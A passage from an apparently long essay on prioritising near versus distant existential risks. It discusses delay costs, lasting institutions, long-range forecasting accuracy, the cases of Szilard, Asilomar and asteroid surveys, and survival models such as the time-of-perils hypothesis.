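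A longer wait to learn the ceiling was also a reason to cut more in the meantime. With D at 50 years and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best cut for 2020 was 14 per cent if people would learn the ceiling that year, but 21 per cent if they would not learn it until 2035.

Governments later pledged, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, to keep warming well below 2°C. A better than even chance of staying below 2°C probably requires keeping greenhouse gases under 450 ppm of CO2 equivalent. That limit is stricter than the lowest ceiling in the model, so on the model's assumptions delay was expensive.

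Later research has added reasons for acting early. In Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva's model (*To Build or Not to Build?*, 2019), climate policy discourages investment in long-lived polluting assets such as coal-fired power stations, which makes the early emissions cuts larger. The model also includes what people learn by installing clean technology. Where this learning makes the technology cheaper, some of the savings expected from waiting will come only if somebody starts early.

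This evidence comes largely from models, and nobody can observe what the other policy would have cost. Not all of it favours early action. According to the economist Charles Sims, sunk costs and political inflexibility, which favour waiting, often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* that the best cuts differed considerably between sectors, mainly because some sectors change more slowly than others.

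Ha-Duong and colleagues made a strong case for starting early when a strict limit is likely and the system is slow to change, but a weak one when there is plenty of time. How early to start work on a safeguard against an existential risk likewise depends on how long the safeguard would take compared with the time left.

### Institutions that keep risk low

In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (2020), Michael Dickens argues that humanity has to avoid catastrophe in every century, while most present work probably reduces risk for only a few decades. Disarmament treaties, for example, tend to break down. He therefore suggests building lasting institutions that will keep reducing risk after their founders die. His case relies partly on survival models in which halving the risk per century is worth more when the risk is already low.

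Dickens takes the idea from Tyler John and William MacAskill, who proposed four reforms. Cargill and John (2021) list them in *The Long View*: government research institutions and archivists, assessments of how policies will affect posterity, assemblies on the future, and legislative houses for future generations. Dickens grants that these reforms might do little about existential risk.

He labels his confidence in the essay "Unlikely". He is about 60 per cent confident that most present work has only temporary effects, and says this belief rests more on intuition than evidence. He gives a one in three chance that extra work on long-term risk does more good per dollar than extra work on short-term risk, and the same chance that institutional reform is the best way to reduce long-term risk. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is one in nine. That may justify studying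 the idea, but it hardly justifies moving most of a budget to it.

The institutions might not last any longer than the treaties. A parliament that creates a chamber for future generations can abolish it. Over many centuries, such institutions would be as unlikely to survive as charitable endowments.

*The Long View* offers some encouragement, but not much evidence. A group for future generations in the UK Parliament attracted 75 parliamentarians with about a year of staff time, which suggests that such bodies take little staff time to start. The housing that George Peabody funded for poor people in Britain still helps them more than a century after his death. But Peabody's is one success among many charities, and people who don't yet exist can't complain about neglect as tenants can.

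Making the institutions harder to abolish would create the problem MacAskill and Assadi describe. An institution that nobody could remove would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If it needed renewal every few decades, later people could correct it but could also close it. Dickens's proposal needs institutions that later people can change but will choose to keep, and nobody has shown how to build them. A more modest version of the proposal is easier to defend, since an institution preparing for a danger eighty years away would not have to last for centuries.

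### If every generation deals only with its nearest risks

Suppose that each generation works only on risks that may arrive within twenty years. A danger will arrive in year 80, and the safeguard against it takes forty years to build. In years 0, 20 and 40, people don't work on the danger because it is too far away. They start in year 60, so the safeguard won't be ready until year 100. This happens even though each generation had good reason to believe, correctly, that its successors would understand the danger better.

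A fund that has grown for sixty years can pay for more people in year 60, but it cannot make up for the missing twenty years. It might pay for a cruder safeguard that takes less time, if one exists. Otherwise, people who follow this policy will always finish too late when a safeguard takes more than twenty years, however long they have known about the danger.

The policy is easy to confuse with the rule, suggested under Dickens's essay, that each generation should reduce only the risks that it alone can influence. That rule leaves no such gap if people apply it properly. The people of year 40 are the last who can start work in time, so the rule makes them responsible for the danger even though it is forty years away. The gap appears when people go by the date of the danger instead of the last date on which they can start.

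The starting date is harder to know because it depends on how long a safeguard would take, which must be estimated before the time to begin has passed. If the people of year 0 think it could take twenty to sixty years, they should plan to start by year 20 to be sure of finishing in time. Starting in year 60 would work only if the lowest estimate was correct.

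## How well people have foreseen and prepared for distant risks

Hardly anyone disputes that we know less about the distant future than the near future. The short-sightedness argument also depends on our knowledge fading quickly enough with distance to change what a researcher should do. In the earlier example, the relevance factors were 0.52 for the danger ten years away and 0.18 for the one eighty years away, a ratio of 2.9. If the second factor were 0.45, the ratio would be under 1.2, and a small difference in how likely or how neglected the two dangers are would outweigh it.

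Knowing what would help also matters more than knowing the date. Engineers in a city on a fault line can't predict which decade the next large earthquake will come in, but they know how to build houses that will stay up. Someone who knew only that a danger would strike on 1 March 2090, and not what it was, would have nothing to work on. Forecasting studies mostly measure whether people can tell what will happen by a certain year, so they test only part of the premise. We can learn more about remedies from past attempts to prepare for a danger, but there are few good accounts of them.

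### The record of long-range forecasts

The obvious way to test long-range foresight is to check how many old forecasts came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. He concluded that we can learn very little from the old ones.

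Some forecasts were clear enough to check. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the true figure was about 370. But a 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000 was less clear, because it could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. A forecaster whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if she was 50 per cent confident in each, but overconfident if she was 90 per cent confident. It is usually also impossible to tell how hard the forecasts were, because nobody asked a comparison group the same questions at the time. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts from researchers who had already done a large one, but found the new study's results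 hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing precise questions and asking for probabilities. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997.

In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 forecasters judged a similar list of 21 and answered 40 questions about whether particular countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders change. Four of the 1988 group specialised in nuclear weapons. In the 1997 group, eleven specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes and secession. The rest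 of both groups were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table also gives the score for assigning every question the same probability, the share of events that happened in the period. This benchmark is harder to beat than it looks, because no forecaster could have known that share in advance.

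| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores worsened with time on both topics, partly because there is more to get wrong over 25 years than over five. Comparing each score with its benchmark allows for this. On nuclear weapons, where expertise helped, specialists' error was about two thirds smaller than the benchmark's at ten years and one half smaller at 25. On borders, where expertise made no difference, forecasters' error was a little over a third smaller at ten years but only about an eighth smaller at 25. These fractions are rough because they come from rounded scores,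 but the contrast between the topics is large.

### What the 25-year scores measure

The nuclear result is weaker evidence of long-range foresight than it first appears. The forecasts were cumulative, so a country that tested a weapon in the first year also counted as a success for the 25-year forecast. Five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved as yes within 25 years, because India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. Four of the five resolved within the first ten years. The only one that resolved as yes in years 11 to 25 was the 1988 question about North Korea, and only four specialists gave a forecast for it.

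Much of the specialists' good score at 25 years therefore comes from knowing which countries would not build a bomb. That knowledge is useful because it lets a government safely ignore countries like Sweden and spend more time on countries like Pakistan, but it is different from foreseeing a new danger two decades before it appears.

The border questions are a better test, because four of the nine changes came after the tenth year. Tetlock and colleagues do not give separate forecasts for those four, but cumulative forecasts were not allowed to fall over time, so the reported averages imply that the generalists gave the four later changes an average probability of at most about 35 per cent. They gave 14 per cent to the changes that never came. At that distance they could still distinguish likely trouble spots from unlikely ones, but only slightly.

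Tetlock and his co-authors say they made the task easy by choosing things that change slowly and leaving out variables that almost never change or that change often. Other parts of the study's design made it hard for forecasters to do well. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so a person who thought a risk was 2 per cent had to write zero. Nearly two thirds of all answers were zero. Such a scale is especially poor for existential risks, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in twenty matters greatly.

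The study estimated accuracy beyond 25 years by fitting curves to the scores and extending them. On these curves, soon after the fiftieth year, border forecasts become no better than answering 50 per cent to every question, while nuclear specialists still do better than that after a century. But that standard is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who answered "no change" to every nuclear question would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. The curves are also based on three periods, all from one unusually calm stretch of history.

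One question in the 1997 survey did look a century ahead. Forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The nuclear specialists' averages were 5, 11, 29 and 40 per cent, and the others' were 13, 18, 30 and 42 per cent. No such use occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But that ranking depends on a single outcome, and if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on the ten-year question.

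The two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years are almost identical, so their different records up to 2022 are no basis for choosing between them. The last of the forecasts can't be scored until 2097. A scored record of century-long forecasts would exist today only if someone had written down precise questions and probabilities in the 1920s, and others had kept the records and gathered the outcomes.

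### Forecasts about threats to humanity

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast existential risks directly. Some were experts on a particular risk, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and that those questions had resolved by mid-2025, so the longest tested forecast looked about three years ahead.

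Even at that distance, forecasters made large errors. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. These were about 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. But they underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

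The climate errors are more relevant to short-sightedness, because carbon capture and clean hydrogen are remedies. People who knew the subject well misjudged by a wide margin how fast a remedy would progress over about two years. A researcher who works on a near-term risk because she thinks she can see what will help may also be quite wrong.

Individual forecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The tournament's median forecasts were better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not occur. The no-change rule is useless as a guide to existential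 risk because it would predict survival even in the year of a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute also examined whether accuracy on the early questions could show whose long-range judgments deserve trust. It found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so the results gave little reason to favor one view of those risks over another. Three years may be too short to distinguish good judges of such risks from bad ones. The answers to the next large group of questions arrive in 2030.

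So people foresee events poorly even a few years ahead, and somewhat or much worse 25 years ahead, depending on the topic. In Tetlock's study, as the forecast horizon lengthened from ten to 25 years, the advantage over the benchmark fell by a factor of about 1.3 for nuclear specialists and about three for borders. The usefulness of preparatory work may not fall at the same rate. If it did, short-sightedness would favour working on a danger ten years away over one 25 years away by a factor of between 1.3 and three. That is within the range that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed for early and late AI, and it would decide the choice only if other considerations were closely balanced.

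### Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear physics secret

Forecasting scores can't show whether anyone would have known what to do about a risk. People who think that someone sometimes does know often cite the physicist Leo Szilard as an example.

Szilard was a Hungarian who had come to England in 1933 to escape the Nazis. That year he began to wonder whether people could release the energy in atomic nuclei (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, each reaction could set off two more, producing an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

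Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan. They disliked secrecy, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money, and correctly thought that his chain reaction would not work. Szilard did not know which element could sustain one, and the reactions he described in the patent used light elements such as beryllium and could not have powered a bomb. Physicists discovered only at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split, or undergo fission. Szilard had foreseen the danger eleven years before the first bomb but was wrong about how it would arise.

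When news of fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939, he saw at once that it might make a bomb possible. In early February he wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and said that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable had come by March, when the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

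Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends then won the support of prominent physicists in Britain, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr also agreed, despite doubting that the plan would work, but the group still needed the support of the French.

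Joliot refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the proposal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, later asked Katja Grace to check whether Szilard's story deserved its reputation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, Joliot's publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard did persuade other physicists to withhold many sensitive results, and his efforts seem to have encouraged more secrecy. Grace judged that, on balance, he probably slowed the German programme, but this may have mattered little because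 it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilard's better-known warning to President Roosevelt, made with Albert Einstein in 1939, led to an advisory committee, but the committee does not appear to be why American work later sped up. MIRI adds that nobody has independently vetted these conclusions.

Szilard's experience supports the short-sightedness argument in one way. The patent was early, technical work on a danger he could not yet describe properly, and it protected nobody. Grace could not tell whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to alert the military, and she thought it did neither. His work in 1939, six years before the bomb, achieved much more than his work eleven years before it.

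But the same story is a problem for Hanson's advice to wait until a danger takes shape. This danger took shape in January 1939, and by the end of spring the French had published the most important early facts. Szilard could act within weeks only because he had already thought about the problem for five years. Someone who started from nothing in January would probably still have been learning the physics when those facts were published.

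Szilard lacked standing in those weeks. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard could have spent the mid-1930s winning the trust of such people, even without knowing which element would split. On this reading, the best early work was the sort of capacity building Ord recommends, and it had to be done before the danger became clear.

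The experts of 1939 also misjudged a danger that was close. Bohr, Fermi and the French team all thought an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, if it was possible at all. They were right about the device they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. But nobody had yet discovered plutonium or thought seriously about separating a large amount of the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. These two materials made the bombs of 1945 possible.

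### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying the combined DNA might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming them. They recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

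People sometimes cite the Asilomar conference as proof that scientists can deal with the dangers of a technology before they arrive. Grace studied this case too, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions, with the warning that nobody has separately vetted them. She found that the dangers behind the conference were fairly immediate, as researchers were worried about experiments that they or their colleagues wanted to do soon. Asilomar therefore provides almost no evidence about how well people prepare for dangers eighty years away.

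Asilomar does bear on near-term risks. The scientists knew more about the experiments than anyone else in the world, and could have tested many of their worries in a laboratory, yet the specific dangers turned out to be practically non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have realised this from what they knew at the time. If not, their precautions were reasonable, even though they were wrong about the danger. In the illustrative table of relevance factors, work on the near danger had a 10 per cent chance of addressing the wrong risk. Asilomar shows that this chance can be much higher, even when the supposed danger is only months away.

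Even so, according to MIRI, the conference appears to have improved laboratory safety practices generally, which could help against accidents its organisers never considered. It also plausibly headed off regulation and helped scientists stay on better terms with the public. Whether that was good for society depends on whether biology needed more regulation, which Grace did not try to settle. So the benefit that most clearly bears on later risks came from making laboratory work safer in general. That remained useful, whereas a precaution against one imagined organism would have become useless once the organism proved harmless.

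### Asteroid surveys

Asteroids are an almost ideal case for early preparation. Nobody can say in which century the next large one will hit the Earth, but astronomers understand the danger very well, so researchers can know what would help with almost no idea of the date. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, asteroids don't adapt to defences, and the laws of motion will be the same in 2100 as they are today.

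In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An impact by one of these could cause damage worldwide. NASA reached the goal about three years late, and none of the large asteroids it has found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

Asteroid surveys have lowered the estimated risk of an impact without making any asteroid less dangerous. If a kilometre-sized asteroid strikes about once every 500,000 years, the chance in a given century is one in 5,000. Once astronomers have found 90% of these asteroids and ruled out a collision with any of them, the chance for the coming century falls to about one in 50,000. Had they found one on a collision course, engineers could have had decades to act. Ord allowed that some early research is worthwhile because it shows whether a risk needs attention, and asteroid surveys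 do this more clearly than almost any research on other risks could.

Asteroid detection is also cheap. Greaves and MacAskill include an estimate of its cost-effectiveness in their case for strong longtermism. Some round figures, chosen for illustration, show how such an estimate works. Suppose that the chance of an impact large enough to end humanity is one in a million this century, and that a survey costing 100 million dollars, together with whatever response it prompts, would halve that chance. If the impact would kill eight billion people, the survey saves 4,000 lives on average, at 25,000 dollars each. If extinction would also prevent eight trillion future lives, the cost falls to about 25 dollars per life.

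The calculation depends heavily on the number of future people, but hardly at all on when the asteroid might come. It requires only the long-run rate of impacts, which astronomers can estimate from craters and from the asteroids they have already counted. Most existential risks have no such rate. Nobody can count past pandemics of engineered viruses or past failures to control advanced AI, so an estimate for either would have to start with someone's judgment.

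In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that developing the technology to deflect asteroids early could itself create a danger, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto such a course. Many more asteroids would be available for this misuse than would need deflecting. Ignoring Earth's gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits.

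The survey makes their warning easier to weigh, because even a perfect defence could now remove at most a risk of about one in 50,000 this century from kilometre-sized asteroids. Building the technology would do more harm than good if the chance of somebody using it to cause an impact of that size were higher than that. A government that wanted to misuse it would have to find a suitable asteroid and then steer it for years without other countries noticing and interfering, so the chance of misuse may well be tiny. But the risk that the technology would remove is also tiny, and astronomers can estimate an orbit more reliably than anyone can estimate the motives of governments over a century.

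There is a good case for surveying asteroids early and building deflection systems later. If astronomers find an asteroid that will arrive in eighty years, engineers will have plenty of time to design a deflection for that particular object. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, because astronomers may not see one until a year or two before it reaches the Earth. In 2022 NASA tested a limited form of deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed the asteroid's orbit around a larger one.

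Sagan and Ostro's point also applies to other risks. Early work with a relevance factor of zero is wasted, but work that makes a danger worse has negative value. Early workers run a greater risk of this because they know less about who will later control what they build. A researcher choosing among projects for a distant danger should therefore prefer those that would do little harm in the wrong hands. For example, a catalogue of asteroid orbits is safer in that respect than a machine for changing them.

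### The cases nobody recorded

These three episodes are a biased sample of early preparation. Grace studied Szilard and Asilomar because people had cited them as successes, and she found that both achieved less than their reputations suggested. Less famous efforts probably achieved even less, though some may have gone unnoticed because they worked quietly.

The larger problem is that historians usually start with a danger that arrived and work back to the person who saw it coming. People who prepared for dangers that never came leave them much less to write about. In a hypothetical example, a hundred scientists in 1934 each spend five years preparing for a different new weapon. Only two of the weapons turn out to be possible, and for those two the early work is worth half as much as later work. Histories would describe those two scientists, so a reader would infer a relevance factor of 0.5,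 even though the average over all hundred is 0.01.

In 1935, Szilard had an idea for a nuclear chain reaction but had not made one work or identified an element that could sustain it. He already believed that physicists should start keeping secrets, but his colleagues could not easily distinguish him from someone whose equally alarming idea was false. If uranium had released too few neutrons, his warning might have been forgotten along with others that proved false, and the few people who remembered his patent would probably consider it a curiosity.

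Missing cases can also bias the record against early work. If a precaution prevents a disaster, people may conclude that there was never any danger and count the warning as a false alarm. And where nobody prepared and a disaster followed, there is no early effort to record, even if a small one would have helped a great deal. It is hard to say whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, which comes from counting only the celebrated successes.

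Muehlhauser similarly complains that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few old predictions that now look brilliant, while those who think it impossible list a few that failed. Tetlock's surveys and the 2022 tournament avoid this cherry-picking by fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers, but they record only what people predicted, not what anyone did in response.

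A fair test of preparation would work the same way. Someone would have to list all the efforts under way against distant dangers at a particular date, wait, and then judge what each had contributed, including efforts against dangers that never appeared. Grant-makers are well placed to keep such a list because they record what they fund and why. By the time of Muehlhauser's review, Open Philanthropy had begun attaching probabilities to its expectations for its own grants, although he admitted that staff wrote most of these forecasts quickly and often too vaguely to score.

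## Whether later generations will deal with later risks

The first-mover argument for leaving later risks to later people holds only if those people will be able and willing to deal with them. If they fail, work on distant dangers is more valuable, because fewer people will do it. Work on near dangers is also less valuable, because it keeps humanity alive only until a later danger arrives. Suppose a researcher prevents a catastrophe that would have happened ten years from now. She has gained humanity seventy years if a danger eighty years from now kills everyone, but perhaps millions if later people deal with that danger and the ones after it.

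### Survival when the risk never falls

How much near-term work loses depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calculates this with a model that starts from unpublished work by Ord. Let r be the chance of extinction in any one century, for people who reach its beginning. If r never changes, the chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − r)^t. Adding these chances together for every t gives the number of full centuries that humanity can expect to survive,

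D = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 1 per cent it can expect 99.

Now suppose that people can lower the risk in this century but not in later ones. Sittler follows Ord in assuming that a given effort removes a given share of the risk, since a percentage point is much harder to remove when few remain. Halving the risk raises the chance of surviving this century by r ÷ 2. If humanity does survive it, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries in all, counting this one. The expected gain is therefore

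(r ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ r) = ½ century,

whatever r is.

| Risk per century | Added chance of surviving this century if people halve its risk | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 | 0.5 centuries |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 100 | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 1,000 | 0.5 centuries |

There is not much future to save if the risk is high, and people can do little to make the future more likely if it is low. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

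Half a century of life for eight billion people is still 400 billion years of life, so the gain is large by ordinary standards. Ord thought halving the risk would also require large sacrifices, since people might have to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century.

None of this favours distant risks over near ones. If the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, halving this century's risk adds 0.5 centuries to humanity's expected future. Halving the next century's risk adds 0.4, because it helps only if humanity survives this century. A constant risk lowers the value of all work on existential risk, near or distant, compared with work on other problems such as poverty.

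### The time of perils

The result changes if the risk eventually falls. In Sittler's example, the risk is 10 per cent a century for ten centuries and 0.1 per cent a century from then on. The chance of surviving all ten dangerous centuries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9 per cent. Halving this century's risk changes one factor to 0.95 and raises that chance to 36.8 per cent.

That is a gain of about 1.94 percentage points. People who reach the safe period can expect another 999 centuries, so the gain is worth about 19.4 centuries. Better odds of survival during the dangerous centuries add another 0.3, which brings the total to 19.7. Sittler gives 19.5 because of a small error in his formula. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth about forty times as much as it would be if the risk never fell.

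The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, is the idea that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high need this hypothesis more than they realise. They usually assume that the higher the risk is, the more important it is to reduce it. But in the constant-risk model, halving this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is, and removing one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point adds a century if the risk is 1 per cent a century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent.

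Thorstad then calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20 per cent a century during the time of perils and lower afterwards. The values below are in centuries of human life at its present value.

| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
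| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same effort would be worth 0.1 centuries. It would be worth much more only if the time of perils were short and the risk afterwards were very low. If the time of perils lasts fifty centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so the level of risk afterwards hardly affects the value of the effort.

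Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this can matter for one near-term project. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending 250 billion dollars to remove 1 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds other existential risks, bringing the total to 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to 50 dollars. That still assumes the programme lowers the risk in every century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is 250 dollars, compared with roughly 100 dollars for good global health programmes.

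Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. Like Tarsney's challenge, his argument gives little reason to prioritize a danger ten years away over one eighty years away, because both probably fall within the time of perils, if there is one.

The hypothesis does favour both of them over risks that come after the overall level of risk has fallen. In Sittler's example, halving the risk in the eleventh century, the first safe one, adds only about 0.17 centuries, because humanity may never reach that century and there is little risk in it to remove.

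### Dickens and Shulman on later risk

In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, Dickens draws a different lesson from Sittler's model. At a risk of 50 per cent a century, humanity would last two centuries on average, counting the one in which it dies out. Permanently halving the risk would raise that to four centuries, and halving it again would raise it to eight. Each halving is worth more than the one before, so he infers that people should prefer to reduce risk in later centuries, when it may be lower.

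The doubling depends on permanent reductions. A reduction that lasts one century is worth half a century at any constant level of risk. Dickens argues in a footnote that if such temporary reductions have the same value whenever people act, they should invest their money and buy more risk reduction later. But the value is the same only if the risk stays constant. If the risk falls as in Sittler's example, later reductions will be worth much less than those available now. Dickens also agreed with a commenter that removing a given share of the risk probably becomes harder as the risk falls.

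In a comment under the essay, existential risk researcher Carl Shulman objected to assuming a constant risk. If the risk were 50 per cent every century, humanity's chance of surviving a million years, a typical span for a mammal species, would be about one in 10^3000, and nobody knows enough to be that confident of doom. Shulman suggested giving some weight to futures in which humanity reaches a stable state of low risk. Those futures last so much longer than the others that they contain most of the expected value, even if they are not especially likely.

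Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall as in Sittler's example, and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 10 per cent a century for ever. Halving this century's risk is then worth

0.1 × 19.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.4 centuries.

The unlikely safe future accounts for four fifths of that. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, defends a probability of this size, arguing that one could reasonably give a 5 or 10 per cent chance to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival, such as space settlement or a benign authority that controls the whole world.

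Uncertainty about the level of risk does not by itself make near-term work more valuable. If the risk is constant but unknown, halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future at every possible level of risk, and so half a century on average. Near-term work becomes more valuable only if safe centuries might follow a dangerous one.

Shulman took Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century and supposed another one in six for the rest of history. Dickens agreed that, on those figures, working on this century's risk is almost certainly more cost-effective. But he thought that a risk of 10 per cent this century and 90 per cent afterwards would probably favour lasting institutions.

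If a is the risk this century and b is the total risk afterwards, the chance of a long future is (1 − a) × (1 − b). The comparison below follows from their figures, though neither of them published it.

| | 1/6 now, 1/6 later | 10% now, 90% later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long future | 69% | 9% |
| Gain from one percentage point less risk this century | 0.83 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain from one percentage point less risk later | 0.83 points | 0.9 points |
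| Gain from halving this century's risk | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain from halving all later risk | 6.9 points | 40.5 points |

On Shulman's figures, halving this century's risk is worth as much as halving the risk of all later centuries, so the easier of the two is better. Halving this century's risk is presumably easier, because it is only one century and people can partly foresee it. But on Dickens's figures, halving all later risk is worth 81 times as much as halving this century's.

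That ratio exaggerates what anyone could achieve. A total later risk of 90 per cent, spread evenly over a hundred centuries, would be about 2.3 per cent a century. Halving the total to 45 per cent would require cutting the risk to 0.6 per cent in every one of those centuries. An institution that halved the later risk for as long as it lasted would need to last about five centuries to do as much good as halving this century's risk.

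Thorstad makes the general point in *Three mistakes*, where he warns against judging present work by its effect on the total risk over all time, most of which present people cannot control. Sittler objects to calculations like the one in the table for a different reason. They treat a long future as all or nothing, although a civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries before dying out has still gained a great deal.

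Dickens's case is much stronger, however, if the later risk is concentrated in a short period. If nearly all of his 90 per cent fell in the 22nd century, people could halve it with a safeguard that worked for only that century, and some people might be able to start work on the safeguard now. Dickens did not think his own figures were very likely, so his inference is best taken as a warning about what would follow if later risks were much larger than present ones.

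### Whether the dangers will run out

The 10 per cent in the example above was only an illustration. The chance that the risk will fall depends partly on its causes. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the risk, later generations may eventually bring them under control. Sittler points out that if humanity survived another thousand centuries, that would be compelling evidence that people had done so.

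Nick Bostrom offers a more worrying picture, comparing technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are white balls (beneficial) or grey ones (mixed), but some may be black balls, which would probably destroy the civilisation that draws them. If the urn never runs out, surviving every earlier invention doesn't make the next one safe. Even if the risk were one in a million each century, independent of earlier centuries, humanity would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for a billion years.

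*The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for much the same view: present threats will linger, and people will keep creating new ones. Nobody has found a way to make people forget how to build nuclear weapons, for example, and people now worry about engineered pandemics as well.

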